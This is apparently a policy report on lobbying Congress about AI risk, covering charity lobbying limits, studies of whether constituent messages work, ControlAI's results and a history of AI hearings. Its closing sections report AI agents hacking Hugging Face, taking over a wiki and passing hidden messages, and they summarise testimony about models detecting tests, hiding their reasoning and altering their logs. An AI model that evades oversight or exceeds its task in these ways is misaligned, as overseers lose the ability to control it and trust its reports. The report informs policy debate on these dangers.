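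"Hold a hearing on AI risk" does not appear to be a request for legislation. The regulations define legislation as action by a legislature, and limit "action" to the introduction, amendment, enactment, defeat or repeal of "Acts, bills, resolutions, or similar items". A committee can hold a hearing without doing any of these. One official example supports this reading. A charity's pamphlet about the dangers of drugs includes a coupon for readers to send to their legislators that says "I support a drug-free America". This is not grassroots lobbying, because the phrase doesn't refer to any particular proposal. In a second example, the pamphlet urges readers to tell Congress to vote for the "President's plan for a drug-free America". This is grassroots lobbying, because the phrase is a widely used name for a pending bill.

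A charity can probably ask the public to demand a hearing on AI risk without drawing on its lobbying allowance. This is an inference from the definitions, not a ruling on hearings, and small changes in wording could alter it. "Ask for a hearing on H.R. 9917, which would make AI safer" probably counts as lobbying, because it names a bill, praises it and urges contact with a legislator. A call for a select committee on AI may count too, because the House or Senate would normally create one by passing a resolution. The phrase "ban superintelligence" has become riskier since Sanders and Casar put forward a bill to do that.

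A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries. A general appeal for an AI treaty could therefore fall outside the definition until those talks begin.

A paid advertisement on television, on radio, on billboards or in general newspapers and magazines may count as lobbying even if it doesn't mention a bill. This applies if it appears within two weeks before a full committee or chamber votes on a highly publicised bill, takes a view on the bill's general subject and encourages the public to contact legislators about that subject. For example, a charity's television advertisement calling for an AI hearing could meet that test in the week before a vote on a well-known AI bill. The charity could try to show that the timing was unrelated to the vote.

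### How much can a charity spend?

IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the limits under the expenditure test. A charity can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for charitable purposes on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a charity with $1.2 million of such spending, the annual limit is:

(20% × $500,000) + (15% × $500,000) + (10% × $200,000) = $100,000 + $75,000 + $20,000 = **$195,000**

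Only a quarter of this, $48,750, can go to grassroots lobbying. The rest can go to direct lobbying, such as a staff member meeting with a senator about a bill.

A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, or on the larger excess if it exceeds both. Suppose this charity spends $60,000 on direct lobbying and $80,000 on grassroots lobbying. Its total of $140,000 is within the overall limit, but it has exceeded the grassroots limit by $31,250 and owes $7,812.50. It could also lose its tax-exempt status if it lobbied excessively over a four-year period.

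To elect the expenditure test, a charity files Form 5768 during the tax year in which it wants the test to apply. Churches and private foundations cannot use the test. Charities that don't elect it are judged under the vaguer "substantial part" test, where the IRS considers all the circumstances, including volunteers' time. That could matter for a group that relies on volunteers to meet legislators. The expenditure test doesn't count volunteers' unpaid time, but it does count what the charity spends on recruiting and training them to promote a specific bill.

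A charity that had already spent its $48,750 could probably still pay for a mailing that asked people to demand a hearing on AI risk, as long as the appeal left out H.R. 9917. If the mailing also urged readers to support the bill, the charity would have to count the cost of every part on the same specific subject, including any background on the July break-ins that helped make the case for the bill.

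## Do messages from constituents change what legislators do?

Messages from constituents can change votes, at least in state legislatures and on bills that few people are following. Two field experiments found that a handful of emails or calls made legislators noticeably more likely to support a bill. Neither experiment involved Congress or AI. The AI campaigns' own figures are harder to interpret, but ControlAI credits only a few of its British endorsements to constituents' emails and most of the rest to its staff contacting politicians directly.

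### What happens to a message

Interns and junior staff do nearly all the work of handling mail. Software logs each email automatically, and many offices have paper letters scanned into the same system, but someone has to enter phone calls by hand. LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence* reports that 95% of the congressional offices surveyed recorded all letters and emails, while 79% recorded calls, so a call may go unrecorded in about one office in five. Very few offices recorded comments on social media.

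Staff also check whether the sender lives in the district or state. Many state legislators' offices discard messages from anyone else, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*.

Staff then sort the messages, generally by subject and by whether the sender is for or against something, though practices vary by office. Most of the messages are form emails, which an organisation writes and the sender only signs. Staff quoted in *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* put the share at 66% or more, and it could be as high as 90%. An office can treat 500 copies of the same text as one item with a count of 500.

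Many offices then give the member a regular summary of the mail, listing the subjects that drew the most messages and the number on each side. This summary can leave out a request for a particular hearing.

A junior aide called a legislative correspondent usually drafts the reply, and more senior staff approve it. The office can then send the same letter to everyone who wrote about that subject. Roll Call's *Constituent engagement over the decades* (2025) quotes a former head of the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. As an intern in the early 1980s, he typed replies from a binder that set out the member's exact position on every issue. In 2024 he was meeting House staff to discuss how AI could help draft replies. The letter still mostly states a position the member already holds. A constituent who asks for a hearing may get back two paragraphs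 on the member's general view of AI, with no indication of whether anyone considered the request.

Few messages reach the member individually. Staff may pass on a letter from someone with unusual expertise, or a story the member could use in a speech. Offices use mail about policy mainly to track what constituents feel and to work out what to send them, according to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which is based on a survey of staff in 26 offices. An office can do both without reconsidering a vote. Counting messages still has some value, because an office can learn from a sudden jump in calls that an issue it had ignored could cause trouble.

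### What staff say influences a member

The Congressional Management Foundation has surveyed congressional staff on this subject since 2004. It asks them how much influence different kinds of contact would have on a member who has not yet reached a firm decision. A presentation by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations, reproduces one set of results. In it, 97% of staff said that a visit from constituents would have some or a lot of influence, compared with 88% for an individualised email, 86% for phone calls and 51% for form emails. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports a later survey in which the figure for individualised emails rose to 92%, close to the 94% for visits.

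These percentages look better than they are because they combine "some" influence with "a lot". For visits, 46% of staff chose "a lot" and 51% chose "some", according to *We're Doing It Right!*, a page by RESULTS, an anti-poverty group that trains volunteers to lobby. "Some" influence is a weak standard if half of staff think a form email meets it. Staff also have an obvious reason to say their boss listens to voters. One of the report's two funders represents trade and professional associations, many of which run letter-writing campaigns, although the surveys were anonymous.

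Two experiments on who gets a meeting, both described in Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), show how far staff members' answers can be from their behaviour. In the first, published in 2005, Michelle Chin asked 96 congressional staff to fill a schedule from a set of imaginary meeting requests. Being a constituent mattered most, and past donations made no statistically significant difference. The second, Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), used real requests. A political group sought meetings with 191 congressional offices and chose at random whether to describe the attendees as local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often for donors.

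The staff in the first experiment may have answered sincerely and still been wrong. People are often bad at predicting what they would do, and nobody was asking them to give up a real half-hour. The same doubt applies when staff say that a thoughtful email would influence an undecided member.

Staff can also be wrong about what their constituents want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and compared their guesses about opinion in their district or state with estimates from polls. The guesses were systematically wrong, and more so among staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

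Letters could correct such mistakes, but they could also cause them, because people who write to Congress are not a random sample. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, cite research that links American legislators' misjudgements to hearing disproportionately from supporters of one party. An office that receives 300 emails in favour of banning superintelligence and none against learns that some constituents care about the subject, but not what the district as a whole thinks.

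### Experiments on votes

Campaigns usually contact the legislators they have the best chance of winning over. If those legislators then vote as the campaign wanted, it's hard to know whether the messages had any effect. Researchers can solve this by choosing at random which legislators receive messages and comparing their votes with those of the other legislators.

Daniel Bergan first did this in New Hampshire, in a study published in 2009. He worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces, and randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups. The coalition's software directed its supporters' emails to only one group. Legislators in that group received about three emails each, according to *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to side with the coalition on two key votes, though the emails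 had no effect on procedural votes.

That is a surprisingly large effect for three emails. But if the groups were equal in size, 20 points is a difference of only 12 legislators, so chance could have made the effect look much larger or smaller than it was. New Hampshire is also an unusual place to test this. Its legislators are close to volunteers, and each represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may be a lot of mail on one bill.

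*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) summarises a larger test that Bergan and Richard Cole ran in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to have a policy against bullying. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, and put anyone who agreed straight through. Legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

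The number of calls made no detectable difference, but the three groups were so small that the researchers could have detected only a large one. Since 22 calls may not be as good as 65, the safer conclusion is that some contact was better than none. Bergan also found no clear difference between the parties, or between legislators in safe and competitive seats.

A third experiment tested information rather than pressure. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. A later reanalysis suggested that the true effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators had shared the results with colleagues.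 But Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, reported a coding error in the reanalysis, so the larger estimate is unreliable.

The New Mexico result is encouraging for anyone who thinks the public agrees with them. A poll of one district includes people who would never write to Congress, so it is better evidence of opinion than letters are. A poll could also backfire if it showed that the district didn't care about AI or opposed the bill.

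Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, surveyed state legislators and found that the volume of messages had no effect on how they responded to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. His explanation is that 10,000 emails now cost about as much to produce as 100, so a large number is no longer good evidence that many people care. Legislators instead judge a message by whether they trust its source.

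This seems to contradict Bergan, but the two studies measured different things. Bergan compared real votes with and without any contact, while Cluverius asked legislators how they would react to different amounts of it. Both results could be true if legislators find the first few messages from real constituents useful and the next thousand a nuisance.

### From state bills to AI in Congress

A member of the House represents roughly 760,000 people, about 250 times as many as a New Hampshire legislator. To match three emails per 3,000 residents, a campaign would need about 760 emails per House district. The effect may not scale this way, because a congressional office gets much more mail and has full-time staff to handle it.

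*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, tries to quantify the difference. Its model starts with effects smaller than those in the two Bergan experiments, estimates how often a shift of that size would flip a vote, and adjusts for population. It then doubles the number of messages needed for Congress, on the grounds that Congress gets more attention. The median estimate is 17,000 messages to change one outcome in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. By this estimate, a campaign that sent 19,000 messages about one bill in Congress would have about a 1% chance of changing the result.

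The author calls the evidence weak, and the range is wide because the model extrapolates far from two experiments. The model estimates how many messages it would take to change a vote by the whole chamber, whereas a hearing requires only one committee chair to agree. If the chair were undecided, far fewer messages might be enough, but if the chair had already ruled out a hearing, even 2.2 million might not be enough.

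Bergan expected smaller effects on issues that are well publicised and divide the parties. By September 2026 the danger from AI was well publicised, but the parties were not clearly divided on it. Before voting on a ban on superintelligence, a member will hear from party leaders, donors and some of the richest companies in the world, and constituents' emails would be a small part of that. Hardly anyone may contact a member about cosponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act or signing a letter to a committee chair, so constituents' emails could be a larger part of what the member hears.

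The state experiments are therefore more relevant to modest requests than to a vote on a ban. But they measured votes that legislators had to cast one way or the other, whereas a member of Congress can ignore a request to write to a committee chair without leaving a record.

### Getting people to write

A campaign also has to persuade its supporters to send messages. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues studied how the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second Brexit referendum, did this in the summer of 2019. The campaign emailed a random 80% of 119,362 supporters whose members of Parliament (MPs) had not backed a referendum, asking them to write to their MP. About 3.4% did so through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1% of those who got no email. Telling people that the matter was urgent, or that their MP disagreed with them, made no difference on average.

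The emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, an average of fewer than ten each. The study measured whether people wrote, not whether any MP changed position. Britain left the European Union in January 2020 without a second referendum.

AI campaigns have a particular reason to test their wording. Magee describes two experiments, with 101,451 people, in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline tested climate messages. Adding a paragraph about the threat to the reader's health or food supply moved opinions in the campaign's direction, but reduced the number of people who signed a petition by 13% for the health message and 15% for the food message. Levine and Kline thought fear had made people less generous with their time. Warnings that AI could kill everyone might have the same effect, although climate and AI audiences could easily differ.

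Hahrie Han tested two ways of asking members of a health-care group to sign a pledge, in an experiment with 3,750 members. Of those who received a standard email, 3.7% signed, compared with 11% of those who received a friendlier email quoting their own earlier survey answers.

### Machine-written mail

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could be fooled by emails that no constituent had written. They sent roughly 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the others. Legislators replied to the student-written emails more often, but by less than two percentage points.

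This experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It used GPT-3, which is many generations behind the models of 2026. Those models can turn a sentence about someone's job and home town into a fluent personal letter in seconds, so the remaining gap has probably closed. The study also measured replies, and a polite reply is weak evidence of how a member will vote.

The more important change is that a personal letter may no longer show an office that its sender cares. *Exploiting Information Power* argues that calls, letters and marches are persuasive because they take effort that people who didn't care wouldn't make. Congressional staff rated individualised emails far above form emails when writing one still took 20 minutes. Now a campaign could send 10,000 different letters on behalf of people who had each clicked a button. Staff were suspicious even before this was possible. In the 2015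 survey that Fitch and colleagues report, 47% believed that most campaigns of identical messages went out without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

If offices can no longer judge effort from the text, they may give more weight to contact that is harder to fake, such as a visit, a phone conversation or a letter from someone the staff already know. This is a guess, but it fits Cluverius's view that trust has replaced volume. If so, a constituent who uses AI to polish a letter should still include details that only a local person would know.

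Congressional offices have begun to automate their side of the correspondence too. Ward told a House committee in *Written testimony of House Digital Service Director Ken Ward* that AI was already helping offices draft form letters, with people still involved, and could later sort and analyse incoming mail. Better sorting might help someone who wants a hearing, since software could pick out every letter that names the House Science Committee. It could also reduce thousands of different letters to a single line on a chart. In the worst case, one AI model writes the letter, another drafts the reply, and staff see only the count.

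### What ControlAI's figures show

ControlAI has published more about its results than most AI campaigns. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reported that more than 30,000 people had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers by January 2026. That is about five messages per person, partly because an American can use one form to write to a representative and two senators.

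If all 195,000 messages in ControlAI's later total had gone to Congress and been spread evenly, each of the 535 members would have received about 364. *Writing Your Representatives* cites 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical congressional office in 2013. The whole campaign would therefore have amounted to roughly a quarter to a third of one week's contacts per office. A member whose district has an active local group would have received more.

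Britain offers better evidence because ControlAI asked politicians there to sign a public statement, and signatures can be counted. lgonza (2026) and a co-author assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum and concluded that ControlAI deserves more funding. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

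By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 politicians had signed, 93 from the two houses of Parliament and 32 from the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. British supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails, which the study estimates led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. That is at least 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. By contrast, about 48.5% of the politicians who were briefed and did not already support the campaign signed afterwards, or roughly one signature for every two briefings.

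Emails look much less effective by comparison, but they are also much quicker. ControlAI estimates that each one takes one to three minutes, so 10,000 emails take between 167 and 500 hours, or 17 to 100 hours per signature. ControlAI had about three people working on the British Parliament. At 1,700 hours a year each, they would have worked around 6,800 hours over the 16 months, or nearly 60 hours for each of the other signatures. By this rough measure the two methods took similar amounts of time per signature, though ControlAI had to pay its staff and the supporters were unpaid. The calculation leaves out the cost of building a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain.

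The effects of the two methods are also hard to separate. An MP might ignore ControlAI's invitation, receive 30 emails from constituents, accept a second invitation and then sign. The signature would probably be credited to the briefing. But an MP who signed after a constituent's email might have been about to sign anyway. Only an experiment that sent emails to some MPs and not others could measure the emails' effect, and ControlAI's figures don't come from one.

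The rate of one in two has its own problem because politicians choose whether to accept a briefing. Suppose ControlAI invites 100 politicians, the 20 most worried about AI accept, and ten of them sign. The success rate is 50% per briefing but only 10% per invitation. Because of this selection effect, briefing the other 80 would probably produce fewer than 40 more signatures. The effect also makes the British rate a poor guide to Congress, where different kinds of offices may agree to meet.

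The totals suggest that briefings don't account for all the signatures. ControlAI counted a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different politician who was not yet a supporter, a signing rate of 48.5% would give about 80 signatures. Dozens of the 125 signatories must have signed by email or before a meeting began, and the study says that some did.

Controlled tests of briefings have been discouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three real lobbyists, one of them a citizen advocate, explained pending bills to randomly chosen legislators. The briefings had no significant effect on whether legislators cosponsored the bills or posted about them on social media. The paper mentions an earlier experiment in which lobbying changed positions when the lobbyist took a staff member to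 dinner, but not when they talked in the capitol.

These results don't show that ControlAI's briefings failed. The lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, about bills that already existed. ControlAI says it often meets politicians who have never heard of the danger from superintelligence, and new information could have more effect on them. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume that everyone who signed after a briefing did so because of it.

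### How ControlAI compares with other British campaigns

The forum study compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for how quickly it recruited politicians. That ranking depends on counting everyone who signed. Almost half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster sit in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected, so the group had about 46 MPs. The table divides the study's figures for MPs alone by the length of each campaign.

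| Campaign | Main method | MPs | Length | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Briefings | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | Pressure from constituents | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | Mass letter-writing and a coalition | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

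By this measure, ControlAI did no better than Zero Hour, which relied on constituents and had fewer staff in Parliament. The Big Ask, run by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, recruited MPs more than three times as fast after about 200,000 people wrote to them. These two campaigns are more encouraging than ControlAI's ten thousand emails for a reader deciding whether to write a letter.

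The comparison is unfair to ControlAI in some ways. Climate change was a familiar subject when both environmental campaigns began, and the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and the early support of Boris Johnson. ControlAI started with no contacts and a claim that many politicians found strange. The Big Ask's 412 MPs also had an easier task, adding their names to a parliamentary motion. All eight comparison campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so we can't use the study to estimate how fast an ordinary campaign recruits.

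An MP could also sign ControlAI's British statement and later vote against almost any particular bill. The statement notes that experts have warned of extinction, says that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but it does not call for the worldwide ban that ControlAI wants.

The campaign has had some results beyond signatures. Members of the Lords held two debates on the subject. In March 2026 a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. The Big Ask was a complete success. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008.

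In Britain the government decides most of what becomes law, and ControlAI has little access to ministers. The forum study counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large companies, so the gap does not prove that the industry got its way, but it does show that the support of many MPs is no substitute for the support of a minister.

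In Canada, ControlAI's single staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the group says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Several ControlAI representatives and allies testified. A committee may have had other reasons to take up the subject. In the United States, the forum study reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met with 18 members of Congress and with staff in more than 90 offices over a similar period, but it gives no endorsement rate.

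### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Supporters of citizen lobbying often point to the Senate's 1 July 2025 vote on state AI laws. That May, the House had passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate removed it 99–1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

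Citizens contacted Congress about the ban. *Writing Your Representatives* mentions that PauseAI US asked its newsletter readers to act. Other groups ran their own campaigns. But Senate offices do not publish their tallies of calls and emails, so nobody outside them can say how many constituents got in touch, or whether the senators who heard from the most people were the ones who changed their minds.

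Senators also heard from people with more power than ordinary constituents. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban in May. In June, 260 state legislators did the same, and 17 Republican governors wrote to their party's leaders in Congress. These officials were defending their own states' right to make laws. A Republican senator can ignore 300 emails more easily than he or she can ignore the Republican governor of the same state. Child-safety groups and musicians' organisations also opposed the ban.

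The margin is misleading too. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a weaker, five-year version of the ban shortly before the vote. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban was almost certain to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators would probably have accepted some version of the ban a few days earlier. By the time of the vote, they had little to gain by defending it, and Republican leaders wanted to pass the rest of the budget bill quickly.

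A fairer test would examine the few Republican senators who were still undecided in late June. If calls to their offices rose before they turned against the ban, and similar senators who got fewer calls took longer to do so, constituents would deserve some of the credit. Without that evidence, the vote is consistent with the calls having a large effect or almost none.

Opponents of the ban were also trying to remove a short provision, and they had a deadline and a senator ready to propose the removal. People who ask for a hearing on AI risk instead need a committee chair to schedule one, and the chair can turn them down by doing nothing.

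## What has Congress already heard about AI risk?

Witnesses have told Congress since 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some have raised the possibility of human extinction. But most AI hearings have focused on other subjects, such as competition with China, fake election videos or medical research. Only one major hearing has been mainly about AI systems acting outside their developers' control. It took place on 30 September 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

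### The early hearings, 2016 to 2024

The Senate held its first hearing on AI on 30 November 2016. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who then chaired a Commerce subcommittee on space and science, titled it "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses came from Microsoft, NASA, Carnegie Mellon University, a cancer hospital and OpenAI, which was less than a year old. The hearing mainly introduced senators to the technology, and it led to no law on AI safety.

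Interest grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings on AI oversight. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member.

At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his worst fear was that AI companies would cause significant harm to the world. He proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

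Witnesses at the hearing on 25 July 2023 said more about catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves.

The next three hearings covered possible legislation, the future of journalism and election deepfakes. On 17 September 2024 the subcommittee heard from people who had worked in the industry. One of them, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that people at the leading companies took the possibility of human extinction seriously. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the same warning to a mass audience two years later.

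In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for licensing advanced models, but Congress did not pass it.

### What nobody challenged

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six Judiciary hearings, which had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. To find beliefs about AI that the participants shared, Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of about three lines of testimony into themes. Three shared beliefs stood out. Industry witnesses put each one forward, and senators took it up.

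Congress has heard that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but admitted that its systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat. Russell, who had come to warn about AI, put its potential value at $14 quadrillion or more but did not explain the figure.

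The participants also assumed that nobody could stop AI. Nvidia's William Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, and the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two of the three witnesses in front of him, Bengio and Russell, had signed an open letter asking for such a pause. This assumption is the most important of Leach's findings for anyone who wants a hearing on loss of control, because a committee that thinks slowing AI is impossible has little reason to ask how to do it.

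The third belief was that American companies were building AI that would spread American values, so strict rules would help China. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried about how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets when China wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values.

The analysis shows that these beliefs were present, but not how common they were. Leach coded the testimony alone and gives examples rather than counts. The paper also overstates the industry's dominance. In its text, ten of sixteen participants are industry representatives, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight came purely from the technology industry and another five had past or present ties to it, so the industry's share was between 38% and 62%, depending on how many of those five are counted. Some of the five were critics of the industry.

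Leach mainly complains that the hearings neglected present harms, such as scams, discrimination and the energy that data centres use. Leach treats talk of vastly more capable AI largely as hype, and describes models as machines that copy and do not learn. That view is hard to maintain now that models have found their own way out of test environments. A campaigner can use Leach's evidence on inevitability, but would disagree with Leach about which dangers the senators missed.

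### The forums behind closed doors

While Blumenthal held public hearings, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, where technology executives and others spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call holding them in private a consequential mistake. They lead a group that campaigns on AI policy, and they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to ask for open meetings and published materials. The Senate released no comprehensive record of the discussions.

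The forums led to a 2024 report that emphasised new funding for AI and contained little about safeguards. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data then stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that secrecy contributed, because the press and public had little idea what the proposals were or why they mattered. That is plausible but hard to test, since the proposals from Blumenthal's public hearings did not become law either. The lack of a record is a more certain loss, because nobody can now compare what an executive told senators in 2023 with what the company did in 2026.

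### China, biology and a roundtable

After Republicans won the Senate and kept the House in the 2024 election, competition with China became a more prominent theme. In May 2025 Cruz, now chair of the full Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where Altman testified again.

On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on China, chaired by Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, heard a more unusual argument. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, said the United States was in two races. He thought it should win the commercial and military race through deregulation and faster adoption. But he said nobody could win the race to superintelligence, and countries could only hope to survive it. He suggested that the United States stay open to a narrow deal with China if each side could verify what the other was doing.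 His testimony shows that a witness can present extinction risk to a committee mainly concerned with beating China. He also gave members who disliked the idea of a treaty plenty of other recommendations to choose from.

On 17 December 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee chaired by John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, examined AI and biological threats. One witness, Dr. Pannu, said Congress could require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder for someone to turn an AI-designed pathogen into a real one. Another, Mr. McKnight, described tools that use AI to work out whether someone has engineered a pathogen. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) gives excerpts from the hearing, all exchanges with Republican members. In one, Dan Crenshaw of Texas said the hearing had covered "all sorts of scary things"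 and asked about the good uses. The danger under discussion was people misusing AI, a catastrophic risk that does not require anyone to lose control of a model.

Members were blunter at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits in time.

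*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Rep. Dave Min's website, also describes questions about pornographic deepfakes, chatbots in federal offices, the war with Iran and how a district could attract AI companies. The session covered so many subjects that Crane's question got short answers. But the roundtable shows that concern about extinction had reached Republicans in Congress several months before the summer's break-ins.

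### The hearing on "rogue AI"

Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September 2026, citing "new, disturbing evidence" in a letter to Altman, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Around the same time, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found at least ten other undisclosed sites where the agents passed messages, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Sanders scheduled his briefing for 16 September. The scheduled speakers, none of them from an AI company, were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

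Two weeks later, Hawley held the public hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", in a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired that usually handles disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. A subject doesn't have to go to the obvious committee if another chair is willing to take it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined.

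Hawley was most interested in liability and wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, thought existing law might already offer some ways to hold them responsible. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

Daniel Kokotajlo warned the Senate about loss of control of AI in a five-minute statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He now leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

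His argument starts with the companies' plan to automate AI research. He said AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and he gave about a 50% chance that it will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. About a thousand AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a company with automated research would run groups hundreds of times larger. People now manage AI systems much as they would employees, but they would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing.

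Kokotajlo then argued that developers are becoming less able to notice when a model has the wrong goals. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have followed models' thinking by reading their written reasoning, but he said this was becoming less reliable. Models that are very good at hacking may also be able to alter the records of what they did. If a model with bad goals helped build the next one, developers might not find out until it was too late.

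He said that the July incident already showed the problem, because the models knew they were going beyond their task and had earlier done reasonably well on alignment tests. His conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because OpenAI had set the models' task, though it had not authorised their method. The incident is good evidence that a model can pass safety tests and then do something its developer forbids, but weaker evidence that a model would pursue its own goals over many months of research.

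Kokotajlo's argument is also hard to disprove, because a dangerous model that can fake good behaviour could pass a safety test. Senators could have asked him what evidence would persuade him that a model was safe. He did suggest checking whether companies had slowed down by seeing if their progress towards automated research began to level off.

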